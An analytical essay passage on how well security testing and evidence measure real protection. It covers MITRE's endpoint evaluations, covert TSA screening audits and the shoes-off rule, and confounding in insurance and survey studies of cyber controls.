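The benefit to buyers is more doubtful. Forrester supports independent testing but finds that many security staff struggle to interpret the results. MITRE sets no pass mark, and nobody has shown how its grades relate to losses, yet Wen Masters, a MITRE vice president, compares the evaluations to the certifications that builders earn for meeting high safety standards.

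### Withdrawals in 2025 and changes in 2026

The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products. Clancy agreed that the evaluations take a lot of staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. He also said that a yearly forum where vendors helped set the tests' aims had lapsed. CrowdStrike did take part, but Igal Gofman, an engineering director there, called the tests "vendor theater" that rewarded publicity over security.

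The three companies may have had another reason. Each had already advertised a 100% result from an earlier round, so a further round could do little to help its marketing and might hurt it.

Voluntary participation also affects the scores. Techzine reports that about two-thirds of participants in 2024 detected less than half of the attack steps, while the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Weaker vendors had left by then, so the rise doesn't show that products had improved. The high average also suggests that the 2025 test was not too hard for the vendors that stayed, however much preparation it took.

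In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the ATT&CK programme. Its members include employees of Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and MITRE (2026) says the council will give advice but have no authority over ATT&CK. In March the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026) advertised that year's evaluation as having "a unified scoring framework, and no vendor-controlled results". A common score would be a clear change from the earlier policy, though it would not necessarily mean an official ranking. Field Effect, one of the vendors that signed up, promised not to adjust its product specially for the test. The results do not appear to be out as of early December.

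In September the British testing company SE Labs launched PIVOT, a competitor to MITRE's test (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Its participants include Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, which had left MITRE's test a year earlier. SE Labs follows each attack from beginning to end to see whether a product only noticed it or stopped it before serious harm, and lets analysts at Gartner and Forrester examine the evidence before publication. It promises a "competitive analysis" of the products, with results due in January 2027. Like MITRE, SE Labs imitates known attack groups and tests only vendors that agree to take part.

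## Covert tests of airport screening and the security theater debate

Vendors in MITRE's evaluations know that a test is coming and can adjust their products while it runs. The US government tests airport checkpoints under harder conditions. Investigators pose as passengers and try to carry simulated weapons or bombs past staff who are on an ordinary shift and are supposed to have no warning. These tests have little to do with computers, but they are among the best-known official tests of a working defence. The results were very bad, and experts still disagree about what they imply for the risk of an attack.

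### The results that became public

Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001 to screen passengers and their baggage. TSA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose inspector general, an internal watchdog, regularly tests it. In 2016, John Roth, then the inspector general, told the Senate that his office had carried out eight covert audits of screening since 2004 (Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*).

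The most famous result was leaked. On 1 June 2015, Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015) reported for ABC News, in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. Their sources were officials briefed on the audit. Other officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA screeners failed to detect banned explosives, weapons at multiple airports*. The TSA's acting head lost the job after the leak.

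The miss rate was therefore about 96%. If the 70 tests were independent and equally difficult, the 95% confidence interval runs from 88% to 99%, so bad luck can't explain the result. How well the tests represent airport screening in general is less clear. ABC News described dozens of airports, while The Washington Times (2015) mentioned eight when covering Roth's findings that September. Roth blamed technology, procedures and human error.

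In 2017 the inspector general tested checkpoints again. Fortune (2017) repeated an ABC News source's estimate that the failure rate was "in the ballpark" of 80%. If both figures are right, screeners caught nearly five times the share of items they caught in 2015. But the number of tests is not public, and the second set may have been easier. According to International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*, the full report and its eight recommendations are classified, and TSA accepted the recommendations.

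Screening of checked baggage did no better. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) told Congress that all four covert tests it had conducted since 2014 had found vulnerabilities. The first test showed that checked baggage screening had not improved since a 2009 report, although TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in between. TSA also had no process for working out why its machines had missed something.

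The public knows two approximate miss rates, both from leaks. It doesn't know which items screeners missed most often, how difficult the tests were, or how often screeners stopped harmless passengers. Keeping some of this secret is reasonable, since a detailed report would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether screening has improved.

### Audits of the tests themselves

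TSA also runs its own covert tests, which the Government Accountability Office (GAO) has audited several times. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) found that TSA had based its testing programme on risk but could do more to fix the weaknesses the tests revealed. FEDweek reported that a later review found the test results to be of questionable value.

GAO auditors observed 26 covert tests for *Aviation Security* (2019). They found that TSA had become better at running the tests, but that one of the two offices responsible did not use information about risk to choose what to test. That office could have measured accurately how well screeners detect an unlikely threat while learning little about how well they detect a likely one.

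TSA was also slow to act on what it learned. By September 2018, it had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities its covert tests had identified since 2015. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2019) highlighted GAO's finding that TSA sometimes took up to seven months to decide which office should start work on a problem. GAO told Congress that DHS had since set deadlines for these steps. Covert tests reduce risk only if someone fixes the weaknesses they reveal, and the number of tests completed doesn't show whether those weaknesses were fixed.

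Staff are also sometimes warned about the tests. Defense Daily reports that a message on TSA's internal network described the inspector general's testers to staff. A senior official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never told the inspector general that the tests had been compromised. After a leak like this, the true miss rate would be higher than the measured one.

### The testers' inside knowledge

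Testers can also make screening look worse than it is. An investigator who knows how a checkpoint works can exploit weaknesses that few real attackers would find. Suppose screeners miss 95% of items carried by people with such knowledge and 50% of items carried by anyone else. If one attacker in five has the knowledge, screeners miss 59% of the items real attackers carry (0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 50%).

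Roth rejected this explanation for the 2015 result, telling senators that the testers were ordinary auditors, according to The Washington Times. He also said that TSA's internal tests had shown similar results (Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*). This makes it less likely that the auditors were just lucky, but it doesn't show how much inside knowledge matters, because TSA's own testers presumably know its procedures at least as well as the auditors do. Even ordinary auditors work for an office with years of experience testing checkpoints. A patient terrorist group might acquire comparable knowledge, but someone acting alone and in a hurry probably wouldn't.

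TSA's new head, Peter Neffenger, made a different defence, telling Congress that the auditors had tested only a "discrete segment" of TSA's defences and that the system as a whole remained effective (Neffenger, 2015). Roth had testified five weeks earlier that the tests covered the system as a whole (Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*). Roth used "system" to mean everything at the checkpoint, including machines, staff and procedures, whereas Neffenger also included defences such as the armed marshals on some flights. Neffenger was right that the tests did not measure the wider system, but for the same reason they provided no evidence that it was effective.

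### What a 95% miss rate implies about risk

Suppose that without a checkpoint, ten people a decade would try to bring a bomb onto an airliner. Other defences, such as intelligence work, would stop half of them, so five attacks would succeed. The government then adds a checkpoint that misses 95% of bombs. Its effect depends on how the ten people respond:

| Response to the checkpoint | Attempts at airports | Bombs past the checkpoint | Successful attacks on any target | Reduction |
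|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten still try | 10 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 5% |
| One tries, nine give up | 1 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 90.5% |
| One tries, eight attack something else, one gives up | 1 | 0.95 | 4.475 | 10.5% |

The last row assumes that attacks elsewhere do as much harm and that other defences stop half of those too. In general,

reduction = 1 − m(1 − d) − ds

where m is the miss rate, d is the share of attackers who are deterred from attacking airliners, and s is the share of deterred attackers who do equal harm elsewhere. A covert test measures only m. Cutting m from 95% to 80% would raise the reduction from 5% to 20% if nobody is deterred, but only from 90.5% to 92% if nine in ten give up for good.

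The percentages also don't show how many attacks the checkpoint prevents, which depends on how many people try and how many of them the other defences stop. If only one person a century tried, a 90.5% reduction would prevent about one attack every 220 years. If the other defences stopped nine of the ten attackers instead of five, the checkpoint could prevent at most one attack a decade, however well it worked.

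A plot that involves several people is easier to catch. If five people must each carry something past a checkpoint, and each has an independent 95% chance of success, there is a 23% chance that screeners catch at least one of them. But if all five use the same method, their chances are not independent, and the risk of discovery could be close to 5%.

TSA often cites a different number, the thousands of prohibited items its officers find each year. This proxy doesn't show how many attacks the officers prevented, because most of the owners presumably forgot what was in their bags or didn't know the rules.

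### Evidence for deterrence

The strongest defense of screening against the covert test results is that even a poor checkpoint may deter attackers. Jeffrey Price, who teaches aviation at Metropolitan State University of Denver, makes this argument in *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (Rahmanan, 2026), an article for TSA's 25th anniversary. The US began screening all passengers and their bags in January 1973. Hijackings of American airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, even though the equipment was primitive.

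The fall is far too large to be chance, but screening was not the only change. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba, a favourite destination for hijackers, agreed to prosecute them or send them back. Many hijackers of that period wanted a ransom or a free flight and hoped to survive. A 5% chance of arrest might deter some of them but have little effect on someone who intends to die in the attack.

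Some evidence suggests that attackers also changed targets. In a 1993 article on international terrorism, the economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports installed metal detectors, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Some of the apparent benefit was therefore displacement, as in the last row of the table.

Price asks how anyone could count the attacks that screening deters. This is a fair objection to critics who demand proof of each prevented attack, but it applies equally to TSA's defenders, because if nobody can count deterred attacks, the absence of attacks can't show that screening deterred them. By the exact version of the rule of three, TSA's 25 years without another September 11 are compatible with a yearly chance of such an attack of up to 11%. That figure covers all of the country's defences together, so it doesn't measure the checkpoint's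 contribution.

Deterrence also depends on what attackers believe. The 2015 leak may have weakened it by revealing that checkpoints miss nearly everything, or attackers may have assumed that TSA had since fixed the problem. Because the miss rate can affect deterrence, an analyst who changes m in the formula should probably change d as well.

### Security theater and its uses

Schneier coined the term "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. He told Newsweek that he invented it specifically to describe TSA. In his view, the two most important improvements since 2001 were stronger cockpit doors and passengers who know they must fight back. He thinks photo ID checks, limits on liquids and shoe removal do nothing for safety. He prefers federal screeners to poorly paid private contractors, and objects mainly to the tasks TSA gives the screeners.

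Price answers that passengers may not realise a hijacking is under way, and that future attackers might have guns or explosives instead of knives. Rahmanan points out that a locked cockpit door can't stop a bomb. The doors and the passengers are a strong argument against searching for small knives, which are now much less useful to a hijacker, but a weak argument against searching for explosives.

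Schneier later conceded that security theater can be worthwhile. His 2007 essay *In Praise of Security Theater* describes a hospital that put electronic bracelets on newborns to prevent abductions. Strangers very rarely abduct babies from hospitals, so the bracelets could remove little risk, but they were cheap and reassured parents who were more frightened than the danger justified. Schneier argued that security is both a fact and a feeling, and that a visible measure can be useful when people feel much less safe than they are. Price likewise sees "valid benefits to a little bit of theater", provided that it has a robust system behind it.

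Reassurance is a real benefit, but it is distinct from a control's effectiveness. An airport could measure reassurance by surveying passengers, and it should report the result separately from any reduction in attacks. Reassurance can also do harm if it persuades people to neglect a real danger.

The distinction between theater and security is less clear when the theater also fools attackers. A fake camera records nothing, but it prevents a burglary if the burglar believes it works. Similarly, a checkpoint that misses 95% of bombs would fail a covert test, yet it could remove 90% of the risk, almost entirely by deterring attackers who believe it works. However, that deterrence can end suddenly once attackers learn the truth, so a good record to date would be poor evidence about next year's risk.

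### How many attacks a measure must prevent

John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, found a way to judge security spending without estimating how often attacks would occur. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), they calculate how often attacks would have to occur for the spending to pay for itself:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost / (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

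They applied this break-even calculation to the roughly $75 billion a year that the United States had added to its domestic security spending since 2001. Suppose the extra spending removes 45% of the risk, and each attack would cost $100 million, about what the failed 2010 Times Square car bombing might have cost had it succeeded. The spending breaks even only if there would otherwise be $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 such attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

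The method is most useful when the break-even attack rate is absurdly high, because nobody then needs an accurate forecast. For example, even if each attack cost $10 billion, the country would have to face about 17 a year to justify the spending. The method is less useful when the rate is something like one attack every 50 years, because experts could argue indefinitely about whether attacks are that frequent. It also requires a figure for control effectiveness, the share of risk removed, which Mueller and Stewart had to assume. Like ALE, it gives no extra weight to a catastrophe beyond its average cost, although an analyst can enter a larger loss.

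Suppose that screening at the checkpoint in the table costs $1 billion a year and a successful attack costs $10 billion. The checkpoint must then prevent one attack a decade to justify its cost. It prevents 4.5 if nine of the ten attackers give up, 0.25 if all of them still try, and about 0.5 if most of them attack something else. Whether screening is worth the money therefore depends on how attackers respond, which the covert tests did not measure.

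### The end of the shoe rule

Security controls tend to accumulate, so governments rarely withdraw one that millions of people encounter. On 22 December 2001 Richard Reid tried to detonate explosives in his shoes on a flight to Miami. TSA made shoe removal compulsory in 2006, according to Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025). Members of TSA's PreCheck programme could keep their shoes on from 2013, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025). On 8 July 2025 the Secretary of Homeland Security, Kristi Noem, ended the rule for everyone.

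TSA's *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025) promised more hospitality and shorter waits, benefits that don't show the change was safe. On safety, Noem pointed to new technology and several layers of screening. *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reported that she also said the department had evaluated the equipment at each airport and was "fully confident" in it. The department does not appear to have published any detection rates to support this.

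PreCheck members had kept their shoes on for 12 years, but their experience is weak evidence of what would happen if all passengers did the same. Members apply to join and TSA vets them, so they differ from other passengers in the risk they pose. An attacker is also unlikely to choose a programme that begins with a background check.

The inspector general was running covert tests at about this time. The office sent Noem an urgent warning on 26 August 2025 and completed a classified report in November. The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the report, wrote that some body scanners could not scan shoes and that the new policy had inadvertently created a vulnerability (quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*). The miss rate is not public.

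In September, before the report was final, DHS restricted a key finding to 13 people. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the list did not include TSA's leaders, who would have had to fix the problem. But a letter from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth notes that TSA's acting head, Ha Nguyen McNeill, testified that she read the final report in November and agreed with it. Perhaps she read a version without the restricted finding, though neither source confirms this. Noem told Congress that DHS had carried out all the recommendations, but in March 2026 the inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote that his office had received no evidence of that.

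DHS and TSA called the report misleading and cited risk assessments and more than 1,000 covert tests of their own, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. Without the results, the number of tests doesn't show whether ending the shoes-off rule was safe. A thousand tests would be enough to compare screening with shoes on and shoes off. If testers kept their shoes on in a random half of the tests, and screeners caught 10% of the items in that half and 20% in the other, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

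In April 2026 Duckworth demanded that TSA restore the shoes-off rule until it had fixed the problem and the inspector general had tested the fix (CBS News, *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*). TSA did not restore it. Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the change had never put travellers at risk (Stepheny Price, Fox News, 2026, *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing 'very concerning'*).

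Mullin's claim is much stronger than the public evidence supports, since 16 months without a shoe bombing would be likely even if the risk had risen considerably. But a vulnerability doesn't by itself show that the rule was worth keeping. Suppose the rule delayed 800 million passengers a year by 30 seconds each, and their time is worth $30 an hour. The delay would cost $200 million a year. If a successful bombing would cost $10 billion, the rule would have to prevent at least one every 50 years to justify that cost. The classified tests may show how often screeners miss a bomb in a shoe, but whether the rule met that threshold also depends on how many people would attempt a shoe bombing and what they would do instead if the rule were in place.

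## What insurance claims and company surveys show about which controls work

Covert tests measure how a defence performs in a staged attack, but not how real attackers respond to it. Insurance claims and company surveys reflect that response because they cover incidents that real attackers caused. Analysts use them to compare firms with and without a given control. These comparisons can mislead because firms choose their own controls, and those at greatest risk often choose the most protection.

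### How a useful control can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 firms are attractive to attackers, perhaps because they hold a lot of money or data, and another 1,000 are obscure. A control halves the yearly breach risk in both groups, from 40% to 20% for attractive firms and from 4% to 2% for obscure ones. The attractive firms know they are targets, so 80% adopt the control, compared with 20% of the obscure firms.

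| Firms | With the control | Breaches | Without it | Breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Obscure | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 112 (11.2%) |

The comparison in the bottom row is confounded, because most firms with the control are attractive targets and most firms without it are obscure. An analyst who saw only that row would conclude that the control raises the risk by almost half.

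Analysts could fix this by comparing attractive firms only with each other, and obscure firms likewise, if they could observe attractiveness directly. Because they can't, they use a substitute such as revenue. Suppose the high-revenue group contains four-fifths of the attractive firms and the low-revenue group contains four-fifths of the obscure ones. In the high-revenue group, the breach rate is 18.9% with the control and 22% without it, so the control appears to cut the risk by 14% instead of 50%. In the low-revenue group, the rate is 11% with the control and 6.1% without it, so the control still appears to increase the risk.

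Differences between real firms are large enough to cause this. At-Bay, a US cyber insurance company, analyzed its own claims in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). Firms in the highest revenue band made claims nearly seven times as often as firms with revenue below $25 million. The small firms were also less likely to buy the best security tools.

Timing can produce the same error. Suppose 200 of 1,000 firms have a control that does nothing, and attackers breach 10% of each group in a year, or 20 firms with the control and 80 without it. Half of those 80 firms buy the control in response. A survey at the end of the year will find that 60 of the 240 firms with the control (25%) had a breach, compared with 40 of the 760 without it (5%).

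Woods and Böhme describe these problems with a causal model in which threat, exposure and security together determine how often attackers compromise a firm. Researchers cannot observe any of the three directly, so they have to infer each one from indicators. For example, the number of machines a firm connects to the internet might indicate its exposure. Studies that leave out threat and exposure can find that firms which spend more on security, or install more updates, suffer more compromises. Once a study accounts for both, security explains an important part of why some firms suffer more compromises than others, especially if the study combines several indicators of security. Even so, Woods and Böhme concluded in 2021 that the evidence could not yet show which measures reduce harm.

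### A ranking from 18 studies

Woods and Seymour reached a more useful answer three years later in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, partly by including industry reports. They included studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers, tested the effect of security controls, and measured an outcome that mattered to the whole organisation, which excluded tests of whether a scanner detects a particular virus. Eleven of the 18 studies came from industry and seven from universities. The studies reported 128 results, but their measures differed so much that Woods and Seymour compared each control's rank within its own study instead of the size of its effect.

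Attack surface, or the ways into a system, was the strongest predictor of incidents, and patching speed was the second strongest. Firms can reduce their attack surface through hardening, which means closing unused network ports, switching off risky services and replacing weak default settings. In 2023 the insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

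Some of a firm's attack surface comes from its size, which it can't reduce without doing less business. In a study of companies that host websites, the number of addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, such as phishing sites on their servers. Tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company with ten times as many customers will have about ten times as many phishing sites even if each customer's risk is the same, so this result doesn't mean that security hardly matters.

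The ranking is also biased towards controls that researchers can observe. Many of the studies scanned firms' networks from outside, which can reveal an unpatched web server but not whether the firm tests its backups. Woods and Seymour call this the searchlight effect and warn against reading much into a lack of evidence for a control. They add that attackers see the same external systems, so those systems may be the most important ones.

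None of the industry studies went through academic peer review, and many left out details of their methods. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top two measures are routine maintenance, not products a vendor could sell. That is a fair point, but it doesn't remove the commercial interest. Two of the studies that ranked patching speed second came from the broker Marsh and companies that scan networks and sell security scores, and in one of them the only better predictor was the scanning company's own score.

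### The ratio of 5.58 for hardening

The evidence for hardening includes a very large effect from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 study by Marsh's parent company. Its analysts matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. They also counted reports of incidents that caused no insured loss. For each question they calculated

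ratio = chance of a claim among firms answering "no" / chance of a claim among firms answering "yes"

| Practice | Ratio | Firms answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 | 96% |
| Management of administrator rights on desktops | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security | 2.23 | 82% |
| Target of 7 days to patch high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% |
| Yearly phishing tests of staff | 1.76 | 89% |
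| Target of 7 days to patch critical flaws | 1.57 | 53% |

Only about 4% of firms lacked the hardening tools, so the ratio of 5.58 depends on a small group. If the study had covered 1,000 firms and 2% of those with the tools had made a claim, the 40 firms without them would have made four or five claims, and the ratio's 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 2 to 15. A firm without these basic tools probably has other weaknesses too, and the unadjusted ratio includes their effects.

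The number of claims an insurer could prevent by spreading a control depends on how many firms lack it, as well as on its ratio. If the ratios measured true effects, giving the tools to the remaining 4% of firms would cut total claims by about 15%, while getting every firm to patch high-severity flaws within a week would cut them by about 47%, because 76% of firms didn't aim to patch that fast.

The two patching ratios suggest that the numbers partly measure how well organised a firm is. Presumably almost every firm that aims to patch high-severity flaws within a week does the same for critical flaws, which score higher. If so, the ratios imply that firms with the one-week target only for critical flaws made 19% fewer claims than firms with neither target, and that firms with both made a further 48% fewer. Faster patching may cause some of the second difference, since attackers use many flaws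 that score below the critical level. But the 24% of firms with both targets are probably also the most diligent in other ways.

Two questions about multi-factor login had ratios of 0.85 and 0.84, which, taken literally, mean that firms requiring it for those purposes were almost 20% more likely to make a claim. Marsh McLennan describes such a result as no discernible effect, yet treats any ratio above 1 as a sign that a control lowers the risk. If chance and confounding can lower a ratio to 0.85, they can presumably raise another to 1.2.

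Firms also had a reason to exaggerate, because insurers could refuse cover to applicants that lacked key controls. Suppose a control cuts the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, but a fifth of the firms that say they have it don't. The average claim rate among firms answering "yes" is then 1.2%, and the ratio of the "no" group's rate to theirs falls from 2 to 1.67. False answers make a control look weaker than it is, while the diligence of the firms that adopt it makes it look stronger. The published ratio doesn't separate the two effects.

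### An Israeli survey that tried to isolate the cause

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to account for confounding. It uses a compulsory survey in which Israel's statistics office asked 2,500 private firms with more than ten employees which of 20 controls they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. The paper analyses 993 of the 2,020 firms that responded, and 46% of those 993 reported an attack.

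Gandal and colleagues focus on six basic controls: a strong password policy, up-to-date systems, two-factor login, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption. They found that, after adjusting for size, industry and internet use, firms with all six were 9.5 percentage points more likely to report an incident. They attribute this to attractive targets buying more protection and to some firms buying it after an attack.

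To get round both problems, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether firms adopt controls but has no other connection with their incidents. A lottery for free security software would be ideal, because the winners would have more controls than the losers but otherwise be much the same. The study instead used a guidance document of more than 140 pages that the Israeli National Cyber Directorate issued in June 2017. Its sample is the 993 firms that knew of the document, and the instrument is whether a firm said it had fully implemented the guidance. Of these firms, 384 said they had, and 609 said they had done so partly or not at all.

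Firms that had fully implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic controls. The paper's estimates imply that they were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the extra controls caused that whole difference, then

effect of having all six = −5.8 / 15.4 ≈ −0.38

or a fall of 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, which are large, have high revenue, sell online and use cloud services, the model predicts that all six controls cut the probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

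The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The p-value is 0.09, which meets the usual 5% standard only under a one-sided test, which excludes the possibility that controls cause incidents. The model also subtracts the same 38 points from every firm. A small firm with none of the risk factors starts at 26%, so its predicted probability with all six controls is minus 12%, which is impossible. The 42% figure therefore comes from applying an average effect to one kind of firm, not from observing such firms.

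A more serious doubt is whether the instrument is valid. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant, and argue that vigilance affects incidents only through the controls a firm adopts. That seems unlikely, because vigilant firms may also train their staff better, respond faster to warnings and configure their software more carefully. The method divides by 0.154, so it multiplies any effect of these other practices by about 6.5. If the six controls accounted for only half of the 5.8-point difference, their true effect would be 19 points, and the riskiest firms would fall from 80% to 61%.

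The paper uses the same 5.8 points in two calculations. The first attributes them to the six basic controls, which gives an estimated benefit of 38 points. The second attributes them to the total number of controls. Firms with all six basic controls had 18 controls on average and the rest had 13, and by this calculation the extra five lower the riskiest firms' probability from 81% to 58%, an estimated benefit of 23 points. The study can't identify the contribution of any single control and doesn't attempt to. A firm's password policy could even have included the periodic changes that NIST had advised against since 2017.

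Gandal and colleagues concede that some firms may have implemented the guidance because of an attack. They argue that the true benefit is therefore probably larger than their estimate. This is reasonable for firms that were attacked first, but the estimate would be too large if vigilant firms were more likely to follow the guidance and also prevented attacks in other ways.

The survey counted an attack as an incident if a firm's security team had to deal with it, even if the attack failed. Only about 10% of the firms that reported an incident, or roughly 46 firms, said that it had harmed them, and the paper doesn't analyse harm. Controls might reduce the number of attacks that staff have to handle because software blocks them automatically or because attackers go elsewhere, but better detection could increase that number. The survey question therefore doesn't support the paper's description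 of its result as a lower likelihood of "being breached".

Research on American hospitals supports the explanation based on timing. Gandal and colleagues cite one study in which hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches. Another separated investments made before a breach from those made after one, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to suffer a breach later. Together with the Israeli survey, this makes it likely that basic controls reduce incidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

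### What insurers have published since

Marsh repeated its analysis with answers from thousands of organisations in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). It reports that firms which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Each additional 25% of computers covered by endpoint detection software was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Multi-factor login that resists phishing was associated with a 9% lower likelihood of a breach than weaker kinds.

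The result for rehearsals casts some doubt on the other two results. A rehearsal prepares staff to respond after an intruder gets in, so it shouldn't do much to keep intruders out. Marsh suggests that rehearsals reveal gaps and encourage firms to fix them. A quick response might also stop an intrusion before it leads to a claim. But well-run firms are probably more likely to hold rehearsals. If good management alone can produce a difference of 13%, it could also explain the differences of 9% and 10%.

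Computer Weekly's *Incident response planning cuts the risk of claiming on cyber security insurance* reports that 91% of firms had endpoint detection, up from 82% in the 2023 study. The share with a target for patching high-severity flaws apparently rose from 24% to 89%, but this may largely reflect a different question, since the earlier figure covered only seven-day targets and the later one seems to include any target. Computer Weekly cautions against comparing the two years directly.

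High adoption also makes a control's effect harder to measure. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) puts the use of multi-factor login at 90% to 100%. If 98% of 1,000 firms have it, only 20 remain for comparison, and they are likely to be unusual. A control can therefore protect nearly all firms even when data on who has it no longer helps tell safe firms from unsafe ones.

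The insurer At-Bay draws on data from more than 100,000 policy years, where one policy year is one customer insured for a year. The ransomware gang Akira was behind more than 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, and 60% of Akira's victims had leading endpoint detection software. Whether this means the software failed depends on what share of all policyholders had it. If 60% did, policyholders with the software were as likely to become victims as those without it. If 90% did, they were 83% less likely, and if 40% did, they were more than twice as likely.

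The only Akira victims that avoided full encryption also had specialists watching their networks around the clock. At-Bay sells this service and advertises that none of its monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025. How strongly this suggests that monitoring works depends on how many customers there were. If one policyholder in 300 makes an Akira claim each year, there would be a 37% chance of no claims among 300 monitored customers even if monitoring did nothing. With 900 customers, that chance would be about 5%.

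At-Bay also claims a "99.999% incident avoidance rate" for the service. If this meant one incident in 100,000 customer-years, At-Bay would need 300,000 customer-years without an incident to support it, by the rule of three. The whole report covers only about a third as many policy years, so the rate is presumably based on something else, such as alerts or devices.

Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes a "Cyber Protection Paradox", in which businesses spend more on security but are twice as likely to suffer an incident as five years ago. Coalition presents its own insurance, which includes security alerts and help with incidents, as the solution. But the before-and-after comparison can't show that security tools failed, because attacks may also have increased.

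The two insurers' data are more persuasive about how attackers get in, because an investigator can often establish that for each claim. Attackers got in through virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff connect to the office from elsewhere, in 73% of At-Bay's 2025 ransomware claims with a known entry point, up from 38% in 2023. Coalition's figure was 59% of the cases in which investigators confirmed the technology involved, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture*. Both insurers found that attackers most often used VPN products from SonicWall.

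This also shows how quickly such evidence can go out of date. In 2023, Coalition found that firms with exposed devices from another VPN vendor, Fortinet, were three times as likely to make a claim. A firm that responded by switching to SonicWall would have been using Akira's preferred target two years later. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, which At-Bay attributes to better filters and to attackers moving to easier routes. An analyst using only that year's claims might conclude that email filters do nothing against ransomware, even though the filters may be the reason there were no such claims.

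### Having a control and running it well

Marsh, At-Bay and the 2024 review all conclude that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) gives several examples from Marsh's data. Firms had fewer breaches when they installed endpoint detection software on every computer and let it block attacks instead of only reporting them. Realistic, up-to-date staff training was more strongly linked to good results than frequent training. Patching that relied on CVSS scores alone was less strongly linked to good results than patching combined with regular assessments and automation.

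There are good technical reasons to believe this. Software that raises an alarm without blocking the attack achieves little if nobody is awake to read it, and two-thirds of Akira's attacks came at night or on weekends. At-Bay's Adam Tyra told Help Net Security that many companies are uncomfortable letting their software block attacks automatically. He said that firms that turn on automatic blocking and watch the alerts can get "almost the same level of protection" as from professional monitoring (Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*). This advice is more credible because At-Bay sells the monitoring, so it runs against the company's commercial interest.

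The statistical evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. Once nearly every firm has a control, the data can show only the effect of differences in how firms run it. Those differences are closely tied to general competence, since a firm that installs endpoint detection software everywhere and tunes it carefully probably does many other things well too. The Israeli survey is similarly ambiguous. Among firms with all six basic controls, 47% of those that had fully implemented the guidance reported an incident, compared with 65% of the rest. The firms that had fully implemented the guidance may have run their controls better, or some of the others may have installed theirs only after an attack.

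Insurers have strong financial reasons to find out which controls work, but they haven't managed it. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) finds that insurers still struggle to tell higher-risk customers from lower-risk ones, partly because they can see little of what happens inside a customer's network. Their customers are also an unusual group. Only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, and in one survey 76% of companies had increased their security spending to apply for it.

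Insurers could learn much more by deciding at random which customers get a control first. At-Bay already offers policyholders a tool against email fraud at no extra cost, and could have given it to a random half of them a year before the rest. If 1% of firms normally make a claim for email fraud each year and the tool halves that rate, a trial with about 4,700 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Large insurers have more than enough customers for this; Coalition has over 100,000 policyholders.

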